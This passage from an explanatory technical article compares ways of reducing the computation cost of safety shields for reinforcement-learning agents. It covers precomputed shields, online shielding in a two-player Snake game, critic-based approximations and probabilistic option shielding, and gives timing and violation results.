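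They also reduced computation by searching no further than necessary. A horizon of three steps, or at most 5,832 sequences, was enough to fix all the simple violations. With such a short horizon, however, the shield misses accidents with earlier causes, such as the badly aimed throw in *Bowling*.

### Calculating in advance

A designer can also do the whole calculation before the agent starts. At run time, the shield then only looks up the current state in a table, which takes almost no time however long the horizon is. Brorholt and colleagues rebuild their shield once every 1,000 episodes, so if each episode lasts 100 steps, one calculation covers up to 100,000 decisions.

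Computing the table in advance requires a model of every relevant state, enough memory to store the table, and an environment that doesn't change before the next recalculation. Bastani notes that verifying a policy beforehand can take exponential time, so the calculation may be infeasible even without a deadline.

### Calculating between decisions

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer and colleagues use the time between an agent's decisions to examine the next one. Many agents don't need to choose an action at every step. For example, a robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end, so the shield can examine that decision before the robot gets there.

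They tested the idea in a two-player version of the game *Snake*, where each snake can turn only at crossings. It works as follows:

1. When the agent's snake enters a corridor, the shield builds a small model of the near future. The model starts from the current positions and covers all the routes the opponent might take, up to h steps beyond the next crossing.
2. For each corridor the agent could choose next, the shield calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision.
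3. If the opponent chooses a route in the meantime, the shield updates the result. It can reuse most of the calculation because only the starting point has changed.
4. When the snake arrives, the shield blocks the corridors that are too risky compared with the safest one.

On computers with ordinary Intel Core processors, the researchers timed 200 calculations for each setting.

| Horizon | Average time | Longest time |
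|---|---|---|
| up to 17 steps | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| 20 steps | under 1 s | about 3 s |
| close to 30 steps | over 10 s | minutes |

Computation time grows exponentially with the horizon, mainly because a longer horizon contains more crossings. Each crossing within reach multiplies the number of possible positions, while a straight corridor adds few. Making the snakes longer had little effect on this time, although it greatly increases the number of positions in the full game.

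By comparison, Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to calculate a shield with a ten-step horizon in advance for a similar game and map size. If each online calculation takes one second, the online shield exceeds six hours of total computing time after about 21,600 decisions. The online shield is the better choice when the agent will visit only a small part of a large world, or when the world keeps changing.

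The designer can no longer be certain that the shield will finish computing in time. Könighofer and colleagues give no worst-case computation time and recommend the method only where the agent can safely wait. A robot can usually stop at the end of a corridor, but a car approaching a junction at speed would have to start braking before it was clear whether the shield would finish. They also advise choosing a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points. If the agent has to make a decision at every step, the shield has almost no time to compute and a much larger model to examine.

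The agent may also still need the shield after training. In 1,000 games played without a shield, an agent trained without one won 870, while an agent trained with one won 698. Adding a penalty for each blocked action during training with a strict shield raised this to 776. With the shield switched back on, all of them won more than 900. To win that often, the shielded agents therefore had to keep running the shield's calculation between decisions after training.

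### Letting a critic estimate the rest

A safety critic can replace the later part of a simulation. Approximate model-based shielding stops its simulations after 15 of the 30 steps, so it simulates 7,680 steps per decision instead of 15,360. Goodall and Belardinelli ran their Atari experiments on an Nvidia Tesla A30 graphics processor, which can simulate many futures in parallel.

Replacing the whole simulation with the critic saves more computation. In the walking-robot shield by Ju and colleagues, the horizon affects only the labels in the training data, so a 50-step critic takes no longer to evaluate than a one-step critic. The extra work comes in training, where the critic needs enough examples of failures and their distant causes. For their robot, extending the horizon from 25 steps to 50 did not improve results enough to justify that work.

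Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error from sampling, but no comparable bound covers the critic's estimate of what happens after step 15, so the designer can no longer check the monitor's prediction. If the critic was never trained on the conveyor belt that leads to the acid, simulating more 15-step futures will not correct its estimate.

### Judging whole manoeuvres

Another way to shorten the calculation is to make each decision cover more time. An agent with five actions that looks 20 steps ahead has about 95 trillion possible action sequences. If it instead chooses among four manoeuvres that each last ten steps, it has only 16.

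Probabilistic option shielding, which Ascari and colleagues published in November 2026, uses a critic to estimate the safety of a whole manoeuvre, so it doesn't need to search even those 16. The estimate doesn't depend on how the agent chooses between manoeuvres, so the critic can learn from data collected by any policy and doesn't become outdated when the agent's choices change. If no manoeuvre lasts more than N steps, applying the exact update N times is guaranteed to produce the right values.

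Besides the one-step shield, Ascari and colleagues compared their method with two kinds of penalty, one fixed and one with an adjusted weight, using the same manoeuvres. On the map where the agent sometimes repeats its last move, a critic that learned during training led to 80% fewer violations than the adjusted penalty and 79% fewer than the fixed one. A critic trained in advance led to 99% fewer than either. On the larger map, the critic that learned during training led to 83% fewer violations than the adjusted penalty. Agents with a fixed penalty never learned to reach the goal there, at any of the six penalty sizes tested.

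The table shows the time per 100,000 training steps on an Apple M1 Pro laptop.

| Method | Larger map | Map with repeated moves |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions, no shield | 100 s | 106 s |
| Single actions, one-step shield | 182 s | 126 s |
| Manoeuvres, no shield | 115 s | 109 s |
| Manoeuvres, critic trained in advance | 104 s | 111 s |
| Manoeuvres, critic learns during training | 156 s | 193 s |

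Using a critic trained in advance added almost nothing to the training time, though this presumably excludes the time needed to collect its data and train it. A critic trained alongside the agent added at most about 0.8 ms per step. It was slower on the map with repeated moves than on the larger map, probably because the researchers updated it eight times per decision on the former and only twice on the latter.

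The results also depend on the paper's assumptions that the safety rules are correct and the sensors are noise-free. And the agent cannot interrupt a manoeuvre once it has started. If a pedestrian steps out when the car is halfway to the junction, the estimate that approved the manoeuvre is out of date. A designer could keep a fast one-step shield running during each manoeuvre to catch such surprises, but the paper does not test that combination.
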